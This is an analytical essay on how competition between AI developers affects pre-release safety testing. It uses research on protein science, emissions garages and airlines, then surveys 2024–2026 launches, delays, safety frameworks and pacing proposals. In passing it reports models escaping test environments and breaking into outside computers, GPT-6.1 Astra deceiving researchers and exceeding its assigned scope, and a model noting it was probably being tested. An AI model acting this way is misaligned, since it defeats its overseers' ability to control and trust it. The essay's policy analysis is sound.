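Structural biologists compete under conditions closer to those of AI developers. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these shapes, to study whether competition makes the work worse. They measured quality with an index of three technical scores, including resolution, which shows how fine a detail the experiment could detect. The scores do not depend on the protein's importance or the scientist's fame.

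Hill and Stein could not directly observe how much competition each team expected, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite a paper on each protein. They based these predictions on facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins with high predicted citations attract more teams. The chance of a race was nearly 10% for proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, compared with about 6% at the 10th. Scientists also finished their work on the 90th-percentile proteins about two and a half months sooner, and its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

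Hill and Stein controlled for a protein's size and complexity, because important proteins might be harder to work on, and this reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%. They also compared the results with those of structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Quality also fell with importance in these groups, but by less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 34th percentile.

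Structures that turned out to be in a race were finished about five months sooner than others but were not measurably worse, which does not fit so well with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that scientists work in secret and respond to the risk of a rival, so whether a rival really existed is a poor measure of the pressure they felt. In a survey experiment that supports this, scientists from several fields expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when the researchers told them to imagine strong competition.

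Structural biologists seem to overestimate both the chance of being beaten to publication and the harm it does. According to iSchools, an association of university departments, 877 of them put their chance of being beaten at 27% on average. In Hill and Stein's main sample, only about 8% of structures from universities and companies were in a race at all. The iSchools summary, which draws on Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), also reports that projects in second place were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, which is a real loss but far from a total one.

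Competition among biologists to finish first is probably the closest comparison for the time AI developers spend on testing before a launch. In both fields, careful work takes time, the first to finish gets more credit, and the runner-up still gets something. Biologists rushed even though the prize for finishing first was limited, which counts against the argument that developers lose little by being cautious when AI leads are short. But AI developers know their main rivals and can see their launches, so they may misjudge the danger of being beaten less than scientists who work in secret.

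In biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can often repair a model that runs on its own servers, which makes rushing less harmful, but it can't recall an open-weight model or undo an attack that a user has already carried out.

### Customers who want a lenient inspection

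In some markets, customers want a worse result, which hardly anyone does in biology. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages decide whether a car is clean enough to stay on the road. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail.

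Bennett and colleagues used 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 garages and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. One more rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Because 93% of cars pass, this means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through. After adjusting for each car's age, model and mileage, the effect was slightly larger, at about 0.09 points.

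The researchers inferred the cheating from the pass rate, so they had to rule out other reasons why garages in busy areas might pass more cars. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition had the largest effect on cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and hardly any on luxury cars, whose owners seldom changed garage. Strict garages also lost customers, since drivers who failed a test were 11% less likely to return the following year.

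New garages reacted to competition more strongly than established ones. They had few regular customers and couldn't win more by cutting prices. The garages provide better evidence than the race game does that firms in a weak position break rules first, because they were real businesses with licences to lose. This suggests that a developer trying to break into the top group may be a greater danger than the leader. But an AI newcomer can cut its prices, so it has less need to compete by being lax about safety.

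The closest equivalents in AI to vehicle emissions tests are the filters that stop people from using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A customer gains from a weaker filter while other people bear most of the risk, just as a driver benefits from a false pass while others breathe the fumes. Developers already compete to block fewer legitimate requests. That may be harmless if the filter has become more accurate, but a garage that passes a dirty car has no such excuse. An outsider could tell the difference only by checking whether the new filter also lets through more dangerous requests.

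The New York results don't suggest that one extra rival would change much. Earlier studies from several places, mostly of an older kind of emissions test, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. An increase of one in 100 is small by comparison. But garages without a nearby rival may still worry about more distant ones, so the study probably understates the total effect of competition.

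Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that credit ratings became more generous after a third large rating agency entered a market where companies paid for their own ratings. If AI developers could choose among competing outside evaluators, those evaluators would have a similar reason to be lenient.

### Airlines before and after deregulation

Competition could also reduce safety indirectly, by leaving companies with less money to spend on it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that those with lower profits had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. The study measured profit, not the number or strength of rivals, so it applies to AI leads only if losing the lead reduces a developer's income. Even then, an unprofitable AI developer with generous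 investors may have plenty of money for safety.

A later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a more complicated pattern, in which airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. A possible reason is that a company close to its target is most tempted to make the small saving needed to reach it. If AI developers behave similarly, they may be most tempted to shorten a test when they are a week from taking the lead, and less tempted when they are six months behind.

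The deregulation of US airlines in 1978 is a more direct test of competition. The government stopped controlling fares and routes, so airlines could compete on price. Rose describes the worry at the time that US airlines' good safety record had depended on economic regulation, and that airlines under pressure would cut quality where passengers couldn't see it.

Those fears did not come true. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compared the averages before and after deregulation. Fatal accidents fell from 6.3 a year to 3.8, and passenger deaths from 168 a year to 122. These figures don't prove that competition made flying safer, because aircraft and navigation were improving anyway. But a statistical study of deaths per mile flown between 1964 and 1986, which one of its authors describes in the Cato article, also found no harmful effect.

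Deregulation removed price controls but left the government's safety rules in place. Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes, which kill customers, destroy expensive aircraft and make headlines. Passengers probably did not keep airlines safe by choosing the most careful one. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, points out that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that the mainstream airlines hardly differ in it.

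The airline record is therefore encouraging only for AI developers that face similar rules and losses. Investigators could also learn from several fatal crashes a year how to prevent others. If AI disasters are rare and very large, developers can't learn how much testing is enough in the same way.

### Where competition raises quality

Competition often, but not always, makes ordinary products better. In their review, Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and car dealers with more competitors kept more goods in stock. Studies of other retailers and of factories found the opposite. Competition might work in a supermarket because a customer who finds an empty shelf notices at once, bears the inconvenience personally, and can shop somewhere else next week.

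Emissions tests don't meet the second condition, because the harm falls on other people. Protein research shows that making quality visible isn't enough either. Anyone can look up quality scores in the Protein Data Bank, yet scientists rushed the most competitive projects because being first mattered more to their careers than a better score.

Some AI safety work is like keeping shop shelves stocked, because customers will notice failures such as a coding model deleting their files. Filters against misuse are more like emissions tests, which mainly protect people other than the customer. Tests for rare but dangerous behaviour differ from both, since customers might suffer from a fault but can't tell beforehand which developer looked for it properly.

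Liability could give developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders as well, and published test results could help customers choose a more careful developer. The evidence from garages suggests that requiring tests is not enough when the tester loses business by being strict. New York suspended or revoked the inspection licences of 175 garages in 2010 alone, after thousands of open and undercover checks, but competition still made garages more lenient.

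## Testing, disclosure and delay at release

Outsiders learn about AI developers' testing from leaks, launch dates, system cards and the developers' own announcements. No outside inspector routinely checks the tests.

### Short tests and late system cards

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023, when no rival was close. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, testers had about a week, according to the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (2024). Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI already led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so if it hurried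 because of Google, it did so to keep its lead.

The Financial Times reported similar time pressure in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3, and people familiar with the process blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The timing fits the claim that competition rushed testing, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the lead about three weeks before o3 took it back. OpenAI may also be partly right, though automated tests are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

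Some developers launched models before publishing their system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its card in mid-April, so outsiders had no card for nearly all of the model's 22 days in the lead. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the model an experimental release and had tested it for safety (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. In the meantime, its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Until a card appears, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own account of its testing, though a late card doesn't prove that the developer skipped any tests.

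Anthropic also released a model without completing a step it had once promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to need the third level of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached the third. Anthropic replied that the 2023 rules were outdated, and later that its current rules defined which capabilities would require the fourth level. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the rules still lacked the detailed warning tests.

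### Launches close together

In 2026, rival developers repeatedly launched models within days of each other. The table lists four such periods.

| Dates in 2026 | Launches | Shortest interval between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | Same day |
| 1–3 September | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Two days |
| 21–30 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | Five days at most |
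| 9–18 November | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | One day |

The exact release date of GPT-6 Sol and Luna is uncertain. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote on 29 September that they had come out the week before, the same week as Claude Opus 5.5.

Many launches this close together could be the result of chance rather than a race. OpenAI launched 14 models in the first 322 days of 2026, by Amar Ujala's count. If it had launched them on random days, any given Anthropic launch would have had about a 20% chance of falling within two days of an OpenAI launch. Anthropic launched at least nine models in that time, so about two should have come that close by chance. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 came that close, and Opus 5.5 may have. The shared date of 5 February is also unremarkable, since nine launches would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one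 such match. These figures would be somewhat lower if OpenAI launched several of its 14 models on the same day.

Some of the timing was probably deliberate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But a developer can time a launch either by rushing out an unfinished model or by holding a finished one until the right day. If it held a finished model, close launches are a sign of spare time. Only the planned launch date or the length of the tests could show which happened.

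System cards sometimes give part of this information. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs on 5 February, the day of the launches. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, the outside tester Apollo Research got early versions of the model in late January, less than two weeks before the launch. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and Anthropic launched without them. This is better evidence of a short testing period than the shared launch date, though Anthropic's own staff had also been testing the model.

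OpenAI also published its card for GPT-6 Astra on launch day. In these cases at least, developers published their cards more promptly in 2026 than Google and xAI had in 2025, even though a rival launched on the same day or two days earlier.

### What developers held back in 2026

During 2026, models from several developers escaped from test environments, and some broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents led to some, but not all, of that year's delays.

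| What the developer held back | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models | February to June | Safeguards against cyberattacks weren't ready |
| A Muse model from Meta | Announced in September | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | August, and again from late September | Incidents |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, never released | Faults found in tests |
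| General release of new frontier models from Anthropic | Announced on 30 November | Filters against misuse weren't good enough |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | November to January at least | Higher standards of security and alignment |

How much we can learn about competition from each case depends on the reason for the delay. A company that pauses after an incident may have little choice, because customers, regulators and its own staff expect a response. A delay after a bad test result reveals more, and a delay to protect people other than the customer reveals the most, because it hurts the developer and mostly benefits others.

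### Four months without Mythos

The longest of these delays was also one of the few that mainly protected outsiders. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with stronger safeguards.

Amodei believes that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". As a rough check, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored within about a point of Fable 5 on the ECI. If Anthropic's February model was already as good as Fable 5, OpenAI needed only two to three months to catch up, and the delay used up nearly the whole lead. But in June Artificial Analysis scored the standard GPT-5.5 five points below Fable 5, so on its tests Anthropic kept more of its lead.

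The delay had no visible effect on Anthropic's revenue, which rose by 145% from the first quarter to the second. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but Anthropic, which was renting computing capacity from xAI in 2026, may not have had enough chips to serve everyone. Amodei mentioned only the safeguards, so a chip shortage is a guess, but if there was one, the delay cost Anthropic less revenue than it would have with enough chips.

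The benefit was also temporary. In October, Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, according to Constantin. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos no longer kept that skill from attackers. The selected partners got access to Mythos in April, so by then they had had about six months to find and fix flaws with it. For the first two of those months, Anthropic hadn't yet released a comparable model to the public.

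### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved Astra

OpenAI paused training twice. According to Axios, the first pause lasted two weeks in August and affected the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' access to the internet. The second pause therefore lasted at most about seven and a half weeks. At 14 ECI points a year, that is about two points of progress, and the actual loss is probably smaller because researchers could do other work during the pause. Any loss would show up in models launched in 2027, so it's too early to tell whether rivals gained from the pause.

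Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. OpenAI never released the model, and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after OpenAI's planned October launch.

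Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 during that time, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by the count in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Yet OpenAI was second to Anthropic on the Intelligence Index on 4 September and still second on 17 November. It cut the price of Astra by 20% when it launched the new version, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. The cut could be a response to losing customers in the interval, but OpenAI had been cutting prices since July.

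OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. Customers give such a model access to their files and software, and they would soon notice if it exceeded its instructions and misled them about doing so. Shelving it was responsible, but Anthropic's delay of Mythos is stronger evidence that a developer is willing to sacrifice profit for other people's safety.

OpenAI also kept releasing other models. It launched the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and, in October, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of Sol. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI placed Terra in its highest category of cybersecurity risk and gave it the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of its task, so it may not have shared the fault that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI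 could hold that model back and still have new ones to sell.

### Delays at Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it. Developers limit access for safety, but also to ration scarce chips or find faults before a wider launch, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of how cautious Google was. Google still launched other Gemini 4 models within weeks.

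Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta's caution as sufficient. A month later, Meta claimed that Muse Wonder had caught up with ChatGPT and Claude. If that was the delayed model, the delay did Meta little harm.

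### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei announced several restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a future model by six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and limited its employees' use of one model while testing continued. News reports sometimes merged these restrictions. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release.

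The release pause is hard to assess because Amodei didn't name the models it covers or say when it would end. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its listing. The pause may have begun after those launches, or it may apply only to stronger models. Either way, customers could see no gap in Anthropic's products when Amodei announced the pause.

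Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training from November to January to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was using the time to move staff to safety work, replace outside software with its own, and build restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model. Some of this also protects Anthropic's business, because a rival that stole the weights would get the product without paying for the research.

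Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. Anthropic's last three Fable models came out 84 and 69 days apart, so the delay is at least half the usual wait for a new version. But Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued. If the researchers find better methods in those six weeks, the next model will be somewhat better than it would have been in November.

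Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The delay also wasn't entirely new to investors, because the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

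*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains the day before Amodei's essay came out. It won't be clear whether Google or OpenAI benefits from the six-week delay until Anthropic releases its model.

### Fourteen days before the next generation

A developer that delays a release can still use the model internally. Anthropic had Mythos in February. If its researchers used the model to help build the next one, the company lost possible sales, but the delay didn't slow its progress. The delay may even have helped Anthropic, since its rivals couldn't use Mythos in their own research.

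The 14-day waiting period that Amodei announced is different because it restricts Anthropic's own use of a model. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait that long before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before Anthropic uses it to build its successor. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

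Two weeks is 17% to 20% of the recent interval between Fable models. The actual loss should be much smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given. Amodei also asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. That is about as long as the interval between Fable models, so a developer would often be training a newer model before it could use the last one for research.

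The exemption is the weak point because Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies, and a better way to make a model follow instructions can count as safety research while also producing a better product. Tech Trenches makes this objection and adds that nobody outside the company can enforce the rule. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

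### How long a developer can afford to wait

The companies that delayed releases in 2026 suffered little visible harm. Anthropic took first place on the ECI when it finally launched a Mythos-class model, and OpenAI kept second place on the Intelligence Index after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. This supports the view that developers can delay a release out of caution for a few weeks or even months without seriously hurting their competitive position.

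But companies choose when to delay, and a developer that expected to lose half its customers by waiting would probably not wait. The delays that happened therefore likely hurt business less than others would have. Most of the companies also had a specific reason to delay, such as an incident, a failed test or a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks. Their decisions don't show how long they test a model when nothing has gone wrong.

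The six months that OpenAI spent on GPT-4 would be much harder to spare today. A developer can test several models at once, so it could launch one every month and still test each for six months. But each model would then be six months old at launch. With progress at 14 ECI points a year, it would be about seven points behind the model of an equally good rival that launched without the delay. OpenAI led Anthropic by 5.8 points in late April 2026, so it would have lost first place if it had spent six months on tests.

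People inside the companies also see a conflict between caution and competition. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in October that the time between model generations was "measured in weeks", KSL reported. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI was advancing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. Some of them feared that commercial interests and competition could influence release decisions, according to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia. OpenAI told Axios it had added safety requirements that could slow future launches, and Anthropic said it might hold a model back even at a commercial cost, as Business Today's *Stop training new models* reported.

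Amodei accepts that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real", but argues that a careful company can counteract it because job candidates and customers come to expect the same care from its rivals. Amodei, who has recruited thousands of people, says he asks those who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. However, he is describing his own company's strategy, and he admits that a careful company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

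The best evidence that competition shortens testing is therefore the accounts of the GPT-4o and o3 launches. Both concern OpenAI and rely largely on unnamed sources. They make the claim plausible, but two launches can't show how common shortened testing is or whether a longer lead would have prevented it.

### What developers choose to disclose

Leaks and company announcements are biased in opposite directions. An employee is more likely to tell a reporter about a test that was too short than about one that was long enough, while a company is more likely to announce a delay than a skipped test. The alarming accounts of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from leaks, and the reassuring ones of 2026 came mostly from company announcements, so comparing them can't show whether developers became more careful.

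The announcements are also hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see when it begins. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Even a long report contains only what the developer chooses to disclose. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission about Anthropic's system cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses unreleased models as well as public ones, which few developers do. But Anthropic redacted parts of it and identified one of the main models only as "Model 2".

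Legal reporting duties also have gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI hadn't reported one incident from May 2026 and hadn't said whether it had reported another from June. The paper suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain this, so OpenAI may not have broken the law.

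Employees could fill some of these gaps, but speaking out is risky. In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but other employees may hesitate to tell anyone about a shortened test.

Evaluators who work inside a company might be a better source. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and given them what Amodei calls "employee-like access". Mowshowitz reports that evaluators at the developers don't get everything an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators wouldn't need those secrets to record when training ended, when each test began and finished, and when the company had originally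 planned to launch. If they published those dates after each launch, anyone could check whether tests get shorter when a rival is close.

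## Written policies and joint agreements

Developers write safety frameworks partly to decide in advance how careful they will be when a launch is close and the pressure is high. But OpenAI and Anthropic also say in theirs what they may do if a rival is less careful.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it makes a known route to such harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI requires strong enough safeguards before releasing such a model. A model has Critical capability if it could open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development too.

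The clause on rivals applies when another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that type of capability, but only after concluding that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stricter.

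The argument for such a clause is that attackers will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Once a rival sells a capable model with weak safeguards, a strict filter at OpenAI still annoys honest customers but stops few attacks. The argument is less convincing if OpenAI's model is better than the rival's, because attackers then have a reason to prefer it.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it. One danger is that every developer could cite the others to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 50. OpenAI could go down to 51. A rival with the same clause could not then go below 50, because OpenAI would still be stricter. Such clauses could therefore lower every developer's safeguards to roughly the level of the least careful developer's, but no further.

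In practice, safeguards have no such score. If two developers are both at 80 but each thinks the other is at 70, each may lower its safeguards to 71, and both could then make the same mistake and lower them again. The requirement for rigorous confirmation should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that requirement.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. This step does not require OpenAI to meet the clause's conditions, such as making a public announcement.

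OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI planned to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It has since classified GPT-6.1 Terra at that level, so the framework's wording on rivals may have changed.

### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old, stricter policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently suggested, similarly, that no single company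 could slow down without regulation.

Anthropic gives a fuller argument in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. Formal models support the argument only in part. In Gan's model, restraint by one developer still achieved about a quarter of what joint restraint would.

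Anthropic now distinguishes between safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other developers do and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. For the stricter safeguards, it has made three promises that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
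| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It would also apply the term if progress reached twice its pace without much help from AI, plausibly because AI was doing the research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which comes close to the second test. But the estimate used a different starting point and, according to WPXI, concerned well-specified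 tasks.

The first promise has little effect when developers are close together. Suppose Anthropic is L months ahead and considers any lead of more than T months significant (the clause gives no value for T). If it stops while its rival continues at the same speed, the promise expires after L − T months. With a three-month lead and T at one month, Anthropic has to wait only two months, so safeguards that take four months to build would be half finished. With a lead of one month or less, the promise never applies.

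Between February and April 2026, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew from about one month of progress to five. A developer in OpenAI's position would not have had to wait at all in early February but would have had to wait up to four months in late April, even if its model had been equally dangerous at both times.

Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models that its competitors haven't released. The first promise doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell how close its competitors are, and the second doesn't apply if it can't tell how careful they are. Uncertainty has the opposite effect in OpenAI's framework, which requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival has been careless.

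These promises are a minimum. Anthropic wrote that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in November it postponed pre-training even though its rivals were close. But if a promise lapses when a rival gets close, employees and the public have little to hold the company to when competition is strongest.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter that asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They were not sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides.

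If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would first define the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would then give any company that passed that point incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. They also want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. A developer that expected to lose ground by complying early would have a reason to wait for its rivals, as it does under purely voluntary restraint.

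Amodei took up the idea in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He did not ask developers to stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

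A developer is more likely to keep to a limit if someone can check that its rivals do too. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-owned Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

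Support from rivals shows that they saw some advantage in a joint limit, or at least in appearing to want one. It doesn't show that they would accept any specific limit, because Amodei's essay didn't commit them to one. KSL reported that some critics thought Amodei and Altman wanted to please investors before taking their companies public.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed a voluntary 308-word accord at the White House. It calls on developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they may advance. The White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how it would monitor compliance.

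Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the voluntary commitments under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies could put pressure on internal teams and on evaluators they hire. The accord has no punishment equivalent to New York's power to suspend the licence of a garage that is too lenient in emissions tests.

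An agreement without penalties can still work if each developer quickly sees when another breaks it and responds. The accord doesn't provide for that either, since each company monitors itself.

### Checking what the chips are doing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for developers to show that they are slowing down. A developer would limit the share of its computing capacity that goes to making models more capable, and publish how it uses the rest.

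First, the developer logs every job on its chips. An entry for a research job includes who ran it, when, on which type of chip, for how many hours, and with what code and data. An entry for a customer's request includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the result will be used in training.

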